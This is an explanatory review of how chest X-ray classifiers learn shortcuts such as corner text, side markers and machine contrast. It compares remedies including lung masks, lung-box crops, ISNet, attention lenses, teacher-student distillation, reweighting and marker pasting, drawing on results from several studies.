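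Teixeira and colleagues combined the saliency maps of all their test images instead of picking examples. For networks trained on whole images, the maps often highlighted the upper corners, where text usually is. For two of the three networks, the combined maps for normal and pneumonia images hardly covered the lungs. The researchers suggest that the networks used the words "AP Portable" as a shortcut. With masked images, the maps mainly highlighted the lungs, although one network's map for pneumonia also highlighted much of the blanked area outside them.

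### Whether masking hides the source

Teixeira and colleagues tested how much information about the source remained after lung masking by training source classifiers on whole and masked images. The classifiers chose among the COVID-19 Image Data Collection, a pneumonia collection from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) and a mixture of the other six sources. For their VGG16 network, the average F1 score for the two main collections fell from 93 on whole images to 78 on masked ones.

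After masking, the F1 for the RSNA images fell only from 98 to 91, which the researchers describe as a strong remaining bias. But 386 of the 536 test images came from the RSNA, so a classifier that labelled every image "RSNA" would score 84. The COVID-19 collection gives better evidence that masked images still reveal their source, because its F1 fell from 89 to 65, while a classifier that assigned every image to that collection would score only 37. Even a perfect mask would not reduce these scores to chance, because most images in that collection show COVID-19 and a network can partly infer the source from the disease.

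Teixeira and colleagues then tested whether networks trained on masked COVID-19 images from one source could recognise the disease in images from another. They put the 418 images from the COVID-19 Image Data Collection in one half of the data and 85 COVID-19 images from two smaller collections in the other. The best network had an average F1 of 74 and an AUC of 0.90. They take this as evidence that the network recognised COVID-19 and not just the source.

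The design does not support that conclusion, because each half also contained 1,000 RSNA images without COVID-19. A classifier that labelled every image from outside the RSNA collection as COVID-19 would have an AUC of 0.93 on the first half and 0.99 on the second. The researchers acknowledge that the shared source leaves some bias. They also ran this test only on masked images, so the test cannot show whether masking helped.

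### A rise in accuracy on British images

Aslani, Lilaonitkul and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors*, found that the internal score rose after masking. They used 18,133 X-rays of 7,629 patients from a British database that covers 52 hospitals and includes patients with positive and negative laboratory tests. An image's source should therefore say less about the diagnosis than when each diagnosis has its own collection. They cleaned the data in steps and retrained a network after each one:

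| Images | AUC for COVID-19 |
|---|---|
| All images | 0.72 |
| Without abdominal and side-view X-rays | 0.75 |
| AP images only | 0.81 |
| PA images only | 0.81 |
| AP images, after equalising contrast, masking and cropping | 0.88 |
| PA images, after equalising contrast, masking and cropping | 0.82 |

The researchers added the last three steps together, so the mask may not have raised the score. Equalising the contrast or enlarging the lungs could have done so alone. It is also unclear why the score rose by 0.07 for AP images and only 0.01 for PA images. Patients who have AP images tend to be sicker, so their disease may have been easier to see once the lungs filled the image. Their masks may also have varied more with the disease, which would have given the network a new shortcut. An external test could have helped distinguish these explanations, but Aslani and colleagues tested the networks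 only on images from the same database.

### Training in Boston and testing at Stanford

Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, ran the external test that these studies lack. They trained DenseNet-121 networks to detect several diseases in frontal X-rays from a Boston hospital (MIMIC-CXR), then tested them on 1,430 other MIMIC-CXR images and 51,627 CheXpert images from Stanford, with one image per patient.

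They used CheXmask's lung masks with an estimated quality above 0.7 and dilated them by 60 pixels on 1,024 by 1,024 images, which leaves a margin of about 25 mm on an X-ray 43 cm high. For the lung-box crop, they cut each image to a rectangle around the mask. They trained five networks on each version and averaged their AUCs.

| Version | Diagnosis, internal | Diagnosis, external | Race, internal | Race, external |
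|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.764 | 0.742 | 0.639 | 0.623 |
| Lung mask | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.630 | 0.566 |
| Lung-box crop | 0.763 | 0.738 | 0.641 | 0.593 |

The lung mask lowered the external AUC for diagnosis by 0.046, far more than the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of 0.005 or less). The crop lowered it by only 0.004, which could be chance. Sutariya and Petersen note that Sourget and colleagues also found that masking hurt external performance.

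The masked networks lost nearly three times as much accuracy at Stanford as the whole-image ones (0.063 against 0.022), although masking hardly changed the internal score. They should have lost less than the whole-image networks if the mask had mainly removed a shortcut that worked only in Boston. Mainly removing evidence of disease should have lowered the internal score too.

The results are easier to explain if the masks added information the networks could use, such as the masks' shape or sharp edges. This information may have made up for the evidence that masking removed in Boston but worked less well at Stanford. Sutariya and Petersen included the lung-box crop partly because it does not create such edges. They did not test this explanation, and differences in how accurately the software outlined the lungs at the two hospitals could have had the same effect.

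Sutariya and Petersen were mainly interested in race. Networks can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, although radiologists cannot, so a classifier might use race as a shortcut. To measure how much the trained networks encoded about race, they froze each network and trained a small classifier to predict race from its internal signals. The AUC for race fell with both the mask and the crop on the Stanford images but stayed about the same on the Boston images.

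The fall in race prediction is more convincing for the crop than for the mask. The masked networks also diagnosed less accurately at Stanford, so their internal signals may have become less informative about everything. The cropped networks predicted race less well but diagnosed about as accurately as before. The average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups at Stanford was 0.078 for whole images, 0.079 for masked ones and 0.068 for cropped ones, so the crop may have made the results slightly fairer.

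These findings may not apply to side markers or text. Information about race is spread throughout an X-ray, and even the distribution of its grey levels can reveal it, whereas a marker is in one place. Sutariya and Petersen also took precautions against shortcuts, such as randomly altering the training images and using only frontal views. They say that preprocessing could have a different effect on networks with a higher risk of bias.

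### Tight and loose masks

The width of the margin around the lungs also affects accuracy. Using 10,486 NIH images, Miao and colleagues compared whole images with their tight masks (a margin of about 4 mm) and loose masks (about 19 mm). They trained two types of network to detect five findings and repeated the experiment with five random splits of the data. The table gives the average AUCs.

| Finding | DenseNet-121: whole | Tight | Loose | ResNet-50: whole | Tight | Loose |
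|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.801 | 0.801 | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.812 |
| Nodule | 0.718 | 0.720 | 0.721 | 0.724 | 0.724 | 0.724 |
| Pneumonia | 0.706 | 0.682 | 0.698 | 0.711 | 0.694 | 0.709 |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.909 | 0.902 | 0.900 | 0.916 | 0.906 | 0.912 |
| Fibrosis (scarring) | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.782 | 0.809 | 0.798 | 0.802 |
| Average of the five | 0.783 | 0.777 | 0.782 | 0.794 | 0.786 | 0.792 |
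| No finding | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.772 | 0.769 | 0.791 |

Tight masks lowered the average score slightly for both networks, and loose masks recovered most of the loss. The pneumonia score fell the most under tight masks, while the scores for masses and nodules barely changed. The lost information about pneumonia was probably anatomical, because loose masks also hide the corner text and most markers, yet they brought the pneumonia score nearly back to its level on whole images. Much of that information must therefore have been within about 2 cm of the lungs.

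Miao and colleagues put more weight on the result for normal images. They calculated a "no finding" score by subtracting the highest of the five disease probabilities from 1, rather than training the networks to recognise normal images directly. An image whose highest disease probability is 0.30 therefore scores 0.70. For ResNet-50, loose masks raised the AUC of this score from 0.772 to 0.791, a statistically significant increase. They conclude that loose masks suit screening programmes, which need to pick out normal X-rays.

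The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The other network did slightly worse with loose masks, and the improvement in ResNet-50's F1 for normal images (from 0.566 to 0.574) was not significant.

Miao and colleagues also split the data by image rather than by patient. The NIH collection averages 3.6 images per patient, so some patients probably had images in both the training and the test set. A network can then do well by recognising a patient it has already seen. The researchers argue that the comparison is still fair because every version used the same split, but the overlap may have raised the scores for whole images more than those for masked ones, since a whole X-ray shows more that could identify a patient, such as the shoulders, jewellery and body shape. That would make the masks look worse than they are. The study had no external test that could settle this.

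### How much lung a mask leaves out

Most lung masks leave out the tissue behind the heart and diaphragm by design. *SCAN* (2017), a paper on a segmentation method, uses a common definition of the "lung fields" as the pixels where the beam passed through lung but not through the heart, the aorta, the other tissue between the lungs or the area below the top of the diaphragm.

Bombiński and colleagues found that 27% of lung volume, about 1.3 litres, lies outside such masks. This is close to Chotas and Ravin's estimate of 26.4% from the 1990s. *A review on lung boundary detection in chest X-rays* gives a lower figure of 15%, but for lung that is "not clearly visible", which may be a narrower category.

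These averages may be too low for hospital patients, because Bombiński and colleagues excluded anyone with an enlarged heart or fluid in the chest, both of which hide more lung.

Leaving out the part of the lungs behind the heart also makes lung area a weaker guide to lung volume. *A Generic Approach to Lung Field Segmentation from Chest Radiographs* (2018) compared lung area on X-rays with lung volume on CT in 108 people. The correlation was 0.80 when the outline left out this part and 0.86 when it included it, so area explained 64% of the variation in volume in the first case and 74% in the second.

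Lung tissue that overlaps the heart is hard to see on a whole X-ray, but dense disease there can still show. The beam passes through both the lung and the heart, so the disease makes part of the heart's shadow whiter. A mask that follows the edge of the heart removes this evidence.

### What a mask hides, finding by finding

Radiologists look at much more than the lungs. Klein, a radiologist at the University of Vermont, says that on every chest X-ray they must check tubes and other devices, the chest wall, the heart and the tissue around it, the lungs and their roots, the airways, the pleura (the membrane around the lungs) and the diaphragm.

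Many of the diagnoses that classifiers learn depend on areas at the edge of the lungs or outside them. Most of the evidence for effusion, pneumothorax, pleural thickening and cardiomegaly is in these areas. In the NIH test images that Chapagai and colleagues used, these four made up 31% of all positive labels for the 12 findings they studied.

Doctors usually judge heart size by dividing the width of the heart by the width of the chest. A lung mask hides most of the heart, but the gap between the lungs still gives a rough idea of its width. If the mask extends 25 mm beyond each lung, a 15 cm gap looks like 10 cm, though a network can learn to correct for this if the margin is always the same. A lung-box crop keeps the heart, and stretching the crop doesn't change the ratio because it scales both widths equally.

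Aslani and colleagues explain that the heart looks larger on an AP image, so judging its size also requires knowing the direction of the beam. The letters "AP" in a corner therefore help with interpreting the heart, but a classifier may also use them as a shortcut. Any of the remedies may remove them.

A lung mask can hide a pleural effusion, which is fluid that collects at the base of the lung. A small effusion may show only at the lower outer corner of the lung. With a larger one, segmentation software may end the mask above the fluid, so black fill replaces the white area and only the shorter lung remains as evidence. A lung-box crop can keep fluid on one side if the other lung reaches low enough, because the box covers both lungs.

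A pneumothorax, which is air trapped at the edge of the lung, can be very small. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a public collection in which radiologists had outlined the trapped air, and the median outline covered 0.8% of the image. On an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, that is about the area of a strip 400 pixels long and 21 wide. The strip would be about 9 mm wide on an X-ray 43 cm high.

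A mask edge 9 mm too far inward along this strip would remove all of the trapped air. Trapped air appears black, so filling the masked-out area with black would make the lung look healthy but slightly smaller.

When the lower lobe of the left lung collapses, it moves behind the heart. According to *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part II)*, it typically appears as a white triangle that may be visible through the heart's shadow. A standard lung mask hides this triangle, although the remaining lung may still show indirect signs.

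Disease beside the heart can also be harder to recognise after masking. Pneumonia that touches the heart is about as white as the heart, so the border between them disappears. The Radiology Assistant's *Chest X-Ray*, a teaching page, recommends examining the lungs' borders with the heart and diaphragm, because displaced or missing borders help to locate disease. A lung mask replaces these borders with its own edge. Adding a margin of a centimetre or two around the lungs would keep the original borders, which may be one reason why loose masks did better than tight ones for pneumonia.

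The lungs extend down behind the dome of the diaphragm, so pneumonia or a tumour there can appear to lie in the abdomen. A lung mask hides this area, while a lung-box crop keeps it down to the lowest point of the mask. Air under the diaphragm can be a sign of a perforated bowel, which is an emergency. A program that sorts X-rays into normal and abnormal needs to detect this air, but a pneumonia classifier does not.

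A lung mask keeps the parts of the ribs that overlap the lungs but removes most of the spine and shoulders. It also hides the tip of a breathing tube, which lies in the windpipe between the lungs, and any air that has leaked under the skin. A lung-box crop also removes most of the shoulders but keeps the windpipe and spine at the level of the lungs.

The table compares the remedies for a typical X-ray, assuming a fixed crop of 8% to 10% from each side and a lung mask with a narrow margin. Its entries are based on anatomy because the studies above measured accuracy for only some of the findings it lists.

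| Finding | Unprocessed image | Fixed crop | Lung-box crop | Lung mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Visible | Visible | Visible | Heart hidden, but the gap between the lungs shows its width |
| Small effusion | Visible at the lower outer corner | Lost if the corner is near the image edge | Visible if the box reaches the base of the lung | Lost if the mask ends above the fluid |
| Small pneumothorax | Visible at the top or side of the lung | Lost if the lung is near the image edge | Visible if the box includes the trapped air | Lost if the mask's edge is slightly too far in |
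| Pneumonia or collapse behind the heart | Faint | Faint | Faint, but larger | Hidden |
| Disease behind the diaphragm's dome | Faint | Faint, unless the crop removes it | Faint, down to the bottom of the box | Hidden |
| Mass or nodule in the open part of the lung | Visible | Visible, unless near the image edge | Visible and larger | Visible if the mask includes it |
| Damage to ribs, spine or shoulders | Visible | Shoulders and outer ribs partly lost | Shoulders mostly lost | Only ribs over the lungs visible |
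| Tip of a breathing tube | Visible | Visible | Usually visible | Hidden |

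## What masking leaves behind, and remedies that keep the whole image

A lung mask removes the word "PORTABLE" from the corner of an X-ray, but it leaves every pixel inside the lungs unchanged. A chest drain that crosses the lung is still visible, and so are the contrast, sharpness and noise typical of a particular machine. Researchers have therefore also tried to prevent shortcuts while keeping the whole image, by changing either how a network learns or the images it learns from.

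### Shortcuts inside the lungs

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found that their networks detected pneumothorax better in patients with chest drains. They tested the networks on 300 images with a pneumothorax and 300 without. None of the images without a pneumothorax showed a drain. When all 300 images with a pneumothorax showed one, a network that detected only drains could have reached an AUC of 1.0. The networks' AUC on CheXpert was 0.85, so they relied on drains less than they could have. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images narrowed the gap between cases with and without drains only slightly, from 0.104 to 0.080 on CheXpert and from 0.171 to 0.156 on the NIH images.

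Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap for MedCLIP on NIH images (0.840 with drains and 0.812 without). But their group with drains included 10,494 images without a pneumothorax, so drains could not help the model rank images within that group. The drain labels are also doubtful, since software found drains in 46% of the test images without a pneumothorax, which seems far too many.

Researchers have also built networks to check whether contrast and sharpness differ between diagnoses. They took 46,894 X-rays without disease from MIMIC-CXR, split them randomly in half, changed the contrast or sharpness of one half, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Since neither half showed disease, the network could only learn the change in contrast or sharpness.

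They then used these networks to separate COVID-19 images from other images. On a collection from Henry Ford Health, where both groups came from the same hospitals and months, the AUC was close to 0.5, as it should be if contrast and sharpness do not differ with the diagnosis. The networks also detected no difference in three other collections curated by medical professionals, but in COVIDx they detected differences in both contrast and sharpness. A COVID-19 classifier trained on COVIDx did much worse on outside images than on its own, while one trained on the Henry Ford images did about equally well on both. COVIDx also has markers and text that differ between diagnoses, so this comparison does not show how much of the drop was due to contrast and sharpness.

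Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a network to classify X-rays by source: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, PadChest or the NIH collection. They used only PA images, so the direction of the beam could not reveal the source. The network correctly classified at least 99.9% of the images from three of the collections and 90% of those from CheXpert. It was given whole images, including text, so much of the information it used may have come from outside the lungs. Teixeira and colleagues' source classifiers still worked fairly well on masked images, but differences in disease between the sources may have helped them.

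The clearest evidence that a machine affects an image away from the margin comes from two Spanish hospitals. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (2024), Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues trained a network to detect COVID-19 on 300 images from a Fujifilm machine at one hospital. They then tested it on four sets of 94 images, each half COVID-19 and half healthy. When they grouped the test images by the values in the network's last convolutional layer, the images separated by make of machine and not by diagnosis. Fujifilm images from the two hospitals were mixed together. Cropping the images to the centre to exclude metal markers did not change the result.

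At the second hospital, the network's AUC was lower than at the training hospital by 0.10 on images from the same Fujifilm model, 0.19 on images from a Carestream machine, and 0.34 on images from a General Electric machine, where it did no better than guessing. All the training images came from the one Fujifilm model, so the network cannot have learned to use the machine as a shortcut. Its classifications seem to have depended on how that model displays the lungs. If COVID-19 had been more common in training images from one machine than another, differences in how the machines display the lungs could also have served as a shortcut.

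### Why a perfect mask does not help

Suppose one hospital's machine produces slightly noisier images than another's. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, of which about 15,000 show lung if the lungs fill 30% of the image. If the noise in each pixel is independent, its strength can be estimated from *n* pixels with a relative error of about 1/√(2*n*), which is 0.32% for the whole image and 0.58% for the lungs alone. If one machine's noise is 5% stronger, the difference is still more than eight times the error after masking.

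In a real X-ray, both errors are larger because noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels and the anatomy makes the noise harder to measure. But hiding 70% of the pixels makes the noise estimate less than twice as uncertain, whereas a mask that covers a side marker removes it completely.

Developers can correct some of these differences. If one hospital's images are simply brighter, subtracting the average brightness of the lungs removes the difference. Differences in how detectors respond to radiation are harder to correct. The General Electric machine has a linear response, and the other two have a logarithmic one. Suppose three parts of the chest let through 1, 10 and 100 units of radiation. If we rescale each image to run from 0 to 1, the middle part has a value of 0.09 on the linear detector and 0.5 on the logarithmic one, and changing the overall brightness or contrast can't make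 the two images match.

Software could apply a different curve to the greys in each machine's images if the developer knew how each machine had processed them. Forcing the lungs in all images to have the same range of greys would be riskier, because pneumonia also changes that range.

### Penalising the use of the background

ISNet is a classifier that needs lung masks only during training. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024) introduced it in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*. The network receives the whole X-ray, but training penalises it for using anything outside the lungs. Each training step works as follows:

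1. The classifier scores a small batch of X-rays.
2. A method called layer-wise relevance propagation produces a heat map for each possible diagnosis. It starts from the diagnosis's score and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit's value of 4 is the sum of 3 from one input and 1 from another, the inputs receive three-quarters and one-quarter of its relevance.
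3. The program ignores plus and minus signs, so evidence against a diagnosis counts as much as evidence for it. It then divides the map by its average value inside the lung mask.
4. It combines the values outside the lungs into a single number, *r*. The largest values count most, so a small marker is not lost among thousands of unimportant pixels.
5. It calculates a background penalty, which with the usual settings is ln(1 + *r*). This is 0 if the network ignores the background and 0.69 if *r* equals the average inside the lungs.
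6. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce both this penalty and the ordinary classification loss.

The total loss is

L = (1 − P) × classification loss + P × heat map loss

where P, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly training discourages the use of the background. The heat map loss also includes a term that keeps the relevance inside the lungs within a normal range. The program has to penalise the maps for every diagnosis, because otherwise the network could use a COVID-19 marker to lower the scores for pneumonia and normal images instead of raising the score for COVID-19.

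ISNet takes longer to train when there are more diagnoses, because each diagnosis needs its own map. Once trained, it runs as fast as an ordinary classifier. A follow-up paper, *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), keeps the same loss.

Bassi and colleagues compared ISNet with an ordinary classifier and with a pipeline that segments the lungs, blanks the rest of the image and then classifies it. All three used the same type of classification network for X-rays. In one experiment, they added a triangle, circle or square to the background of each training image according to its diagnosis. They tested the networks with the same shapes, with no shapes, and with shapes that pointed to the wrong diagnosis. They also trained networks on images from mixed sources, without added shapes, and tested them on images from other sources. The table gives the average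 F1 score as a percentage.

| Test | Ordinary classifier | Segment, then classify | ISNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, same shapes as in training | 77.5 | 61.8 | 77.5 |
| COVID-19, shapes removed | 43.4 | 61.9 | 77.5 |
| COVID-19, misleading shapes | 19.5 | 61.8 | 77.5 |
| COVID-19, no shapes in training, external | 54.6 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Tuberculosis, no shapes in training, external | 56.6 | 57.6 | 73.8 |

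The shapes had no effect on either ISNet or the pipeline, so resistance to them cannot explain why ISNet scored higher. Bassi and colleagues suggest that the pipeline may have learned rules based on the shape of the lungs. Another possible reason is that the pipeline, unlike ISNet, has to segment every new image, so segmentation errors at a new hospital affect its results.

The tuberculosis result is consistent with ISNet having removed a real shortcut. The diseased and healthy training images came from different collections. On internal images, ISNet's F1 was 97.4, slightly lower than the ordinary classifier's score of over 98.5, but on external images it was 17 points higher than the ordinary classifier's. These experiments included real markers, and heat maps of some tuberculosis X-rays showed that ISNet and the pipeline ignored letters near the neck and shoulder. The maps are weaker evidence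 for ISNet than for the pipeline because ISNet was trained to reduce their values outside the lungs. Swapping markers would be a more independent test.

ISNet was also 70% to 108% faster than the pipeline and had almost 80% fewer parameters. When Bassi and colleagues trained the pipeline on masked images and then left out the segmentation step, its F1 for COVID-19 fell from 64.5 to 21.7, so developers cannot get the same saving that way.

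Although ISNet receives the whole image, it learns to ignore much of it. With a standard lung mask, the heart and any lung tissue behind it count as background, so the network loses much the same evidence as it would with masking. Developers could draw the training masks to include the heart. ISNet's penalty does not address drains, contrast or noise inside the lungs.

### Painting out the shortcut automatically

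A method that needs no masks or marker labels comes from Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*. They place an "attention lens" in front of the classifier to edit each image before classification. The lens contains two U-Nets. One produces a map, A, of where to change the image, with values from 0 to 1, and the other produces replacement pixels, R. The edited image is

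I′ = A·R + (1 − A)·I

where I is the original. Where A is 0 the image stays the same, and where A is 1 the replacement takes over.

The classifier is trained to make the right diagnosis, while the lens is trained to make it fail by removing whatever it relies on. To stop the lens from erasing the disease, the researchers limited the capacity of the network that chooses where to edit, so it can find only simple features. They also penalised the lens for changing more than a small share of the image. For chest X-rays this share was 0.25%. On a 224 by 224 image that would be about 125 pixels, or a square 11 pixels wide, which is enough to fit a side marker letter about eight pixels tall.

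Müller and colleagues measured accuracy only for photographs, using shortcuts they had added themselves. When the task was to tell geese from pelicans, adding a logo to the training images lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 79% to 52%, and the lens raised it to 74%. For a watermark across the whole picture, the lens raised accuracy only from 52% to 61%. The lens made no clear difference when there was no shortcut.

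The researchers had no shortcut-free test images for a collection of real COVID-19, pneumonia and healthy X-rays, so they relied on example edits and saliency maps. The lens removed text and markers, and the classifier's attention moved from the corners towards the lungs. These results are encouraging, but they do not show that diagnosis improved.

The method assumes that shortcuts are smaller than signs of disease, which is not always true in chest X-rays. A small pneumothorax can cover less than 1% of the image, so a lens allowed to change more might erase it. Müller and colleagues leave shortcuts that affect the whole image to future work. During training, they gave the classifier an unedited copy of each image, because otherwise the classifier stopped using the shortcut, the lens stopped removing it, and the cycle began again. The classifier may therefore still use the shortcut when it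 is present, so a hospital would probably have to run the lens on every new X-ray, which would add two networks to each prediction.

### Learning from a cleaner set of images

Developers may be able to clean a few hundred X-rays even if they can't clean hundreds of thousands. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* uses such a small, clean set to train a "teacher" network. In a process called knowledge distillation, the teacher then guides a "student" network trained on the larger, biased collection.

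Linear probes on the layers of both networks estimate the probability of disease at each depth. The student's loss combines its ordinary classification loss with a penalty for disagreeing with the teacher's probes. If the student gives a probability *p* and the teacher *q*, the penalty for one image at one layer is

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

If the teacher gives 0.70, a student that gives 0.75 has a penalty of 0.006, while one that gives 0.99 has a penalty of 0.31. A student that becomes very confident in an early layer because of a square in the corner therefore incurs a large penalty, even if its diagnosis is right.

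The study used 2,914 CheXpert images for pneumothorax, reserved a fifth of them for the teacher model, and added artificial squares or noise to the student model's images. The table gives the difference in detection rate, in percentage points, between images that fitted the training pattern and images that did not, at the 85% correlation setting. CutOut blanks random areas during training, and CutMix replaces them with patches from other images.

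| Added feature | Ordinary training | CutOut | CutMix | With teacher | Trained without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, fixed position | 73.5 | 65.6 | 21.1 | 10.6 | 2.0 |
| Square, random position | 42.3 | 37.4 | 9.7 | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| Noise | 74.5 | 81.0 | 73.3 | 34.8 | 13.1 |

The teacher removed most of the reliance on squares but only about half of the reliance on noise, which more closely imitates a difference between machines. Guidance in the middle layers was essential. When the fixed square always accompanied the disease, the difference was 8 points with guidance at five of the middle layers and 66 points with guidance only at the final output. The student also reached an AUC of 0.76 on MIMIC-CXR images from another hospital, compared with 0.55 for ordinary training.

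The student runs alone after training, so the method adds no computation at prediction time. It does need clean images, which were easy to obtain in this experiment because the researchers had added the shortcuts themselves. With real markers, somebody would have to find images in which the marker is unrelated to the diagnosis. Mistakes in choosing these images matter, since a fixed square on only 5% of the teacher's diseased images noticeably weakened the effect. The teacher can also pass on shortcuts that nobody has removed. For example, images without added squares may still contain chest drains, which are common in pneumothorax images.

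The clean images can also be labeled for a different diagnosis from the one the classifier will finally detect. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) first trained a network on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, then trained it to detect pneumonia in a group of patients where pneumonia was not correlated with the shortcut. They froze all the layers except the last and retrained that layer to detect heart failure in data where the shortcut predicted the diagnosis. The last layer can only combine features the network has already learned, so it has less opportunity to pick up a new shortcut.

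They tested this on patients with acute respiratory failure. In one experiment, every training patient with heart failure was at least 63 years old and every training patient without it was younger, while age and heart failure were unrelated in the test set. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.66, and the frozen network gave 0.84. The test set had only 111 patients, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.54 to 0.77 and 0.73 to 0.92). Freezing the layers after training on the two public collections alone worked less well.

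The approach adds no computation at prediction time and does not require every image to be labelled for the shortcut, but it does require a second diagnosis that is medically related to the first and not correlated with the shortcut. Pneumonia would be a poor choice for data like Zech and colleagues', because it was much more common at one hospital than the others. The frozen layers may also represent the marker already, in which case the last layer can use it. Jabbour and colleagues tested patient characteristics, pacemakers and a difference in blurring that they added themselves, but not side markers.

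### Collecting and balancing the images

Where possible, it is better to collect diseased and healthy images from the same machines, wards and months. The machine's contrast and the hospital's marker are then poor predictors of the diagnosis, even if a network can recognise both. When DeGrave and colleagues chose their negative images this way, their network did better on external images. This requires records of where and how each image was taken, but no marker labels or extra computation at prediction time.

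Even when sick and healthy patients come from the same hospital, a classifier can still learn a shortcut if the sick ones have portable X-rays and the healthier ones go to the radiology department. Developers need images from patients with and without the disease for each combination of machine, beam direction and ward. Two hospitals with three machines each and two beam directions already give 12 combinations before wards are counted, and some may contain almost no healthy patients.

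After images have been collected, developers can balance disease prevalence between sites, which removed most of the gap between internal and external results in Zech and colleagues' artificial cohorts. If hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 images, with pneumonia in 300 of A's and 20 of B's, developers would have to discard 286 of A's pneumonia images to lower its rate to 2%.

They could instead keep all the images and weight each one by the overall rate of its diagnosis divided by the rate at its hospital. The overall pneumonia rate is 16%, so each pneumonia image from A counts as 0.16/0.30, or 0.53, and each one from B as 0.16/0.02, or 8. Both hospitals then have a weighted rate of 16%. But B's 20 pneumonia images count as 160, and a network may memorise them instead of learning what they have in common. Jabbour and colleagues argue that resampling is unlikely to work across many hospitals,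 particularly when data are scarce or the prevalence is unknown.

Methods that give some training images more weight than others have similar limits. In the distillation experiments, Group DRO, which uses shortcut labels to focus on the group with the worst results, reduced the 73.5-point difference for the fixed square only to 62.4 points. Just Train Twice, which needs no such labels and gives extra weight to images that a first network misclassified, reduced it to 53.3 points. The researchers did not tune either method for these images.

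Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues propose training a separate network for each model of X-ray machine. A network then cannot use differences between machine models to predict the diagnosis, but it can still use markers and text that differ between wards. Each network also needs enough images of diseased and healthy patients from its machine model, and a hospital that buys a new model has to wait for a new network.

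### Making markers uninformative

Developers can also change the training images so that the marker no longer predicts the diagnosis. *RadPRISM* (2026), a method for training image models on radiology reports, blanks the upper left corner of a training image with a probability of 70% and the upper right with a probability of 85%. Each blank patch covers 20% of the image's height and 25% of its width. The patches are equally likely whatever the diagnosis, so a model can't use them to predict it. But a marker in the upper left stays visible about 30% of the time, and in those cases it still predicts the diagnosis. On an upright X-ray of 35 by 43 cm, each patch measures almost 9 cm by 9 cm, enough to hide the outer part of the top of a lung.

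Image generators could change features that are harder to cover. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that redraws an X-ray to change the beam direction, the patient's sex, age or effusion status, or the presence of a medical device. The paper reports that the model's images can reduce shortcut learning in a classifier. The model has no setting for side markers.

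Training on generated images can introduce new errors. *RoentMod* added single findings to real X-rays and included the edited images in training. This improved the AUC on NIH and MIMIC-CXR images and corrected most of the shortcuts between diseases. But because each edit added only one finding, the network learned to underestimate other findings when one was already present.

For side markers, pasting is simpler than generating a new X-ray. The developer covers each original marker with one drawn at random from a pool of markers from all the hospitals, using the same pool for every diagnosis. Suppose hospital A's style of marker appears on 80% of diseased images and 20% of healthy ones, and hospital B's appears on the rest. The marker alone has an AUC of 0.80. If the developer replaces a share *q* of the markers, choosing either style with equal probability, the AUC becomes

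(1 + 0.6 × (1 − *q*)) / 2.

Replacing half of the markers lowers it to 0.65, replacing 90% to 0.53, and replacing all of them to 0.50. These figures hold if the network cannot distinguish a pasted marker from an original. If it can, it may learn to rely only on the originals.

This requires text detection software or people to locate every marker in the training images. It leaves the lungs and heart untouched unless a marker lies over them, and it does not change other signs of which hospital an image came from, such as contrast or border width. The developer makes these changes only during training, so hospitals can keep their markers and the classifier can read new X-rays without extra processing.
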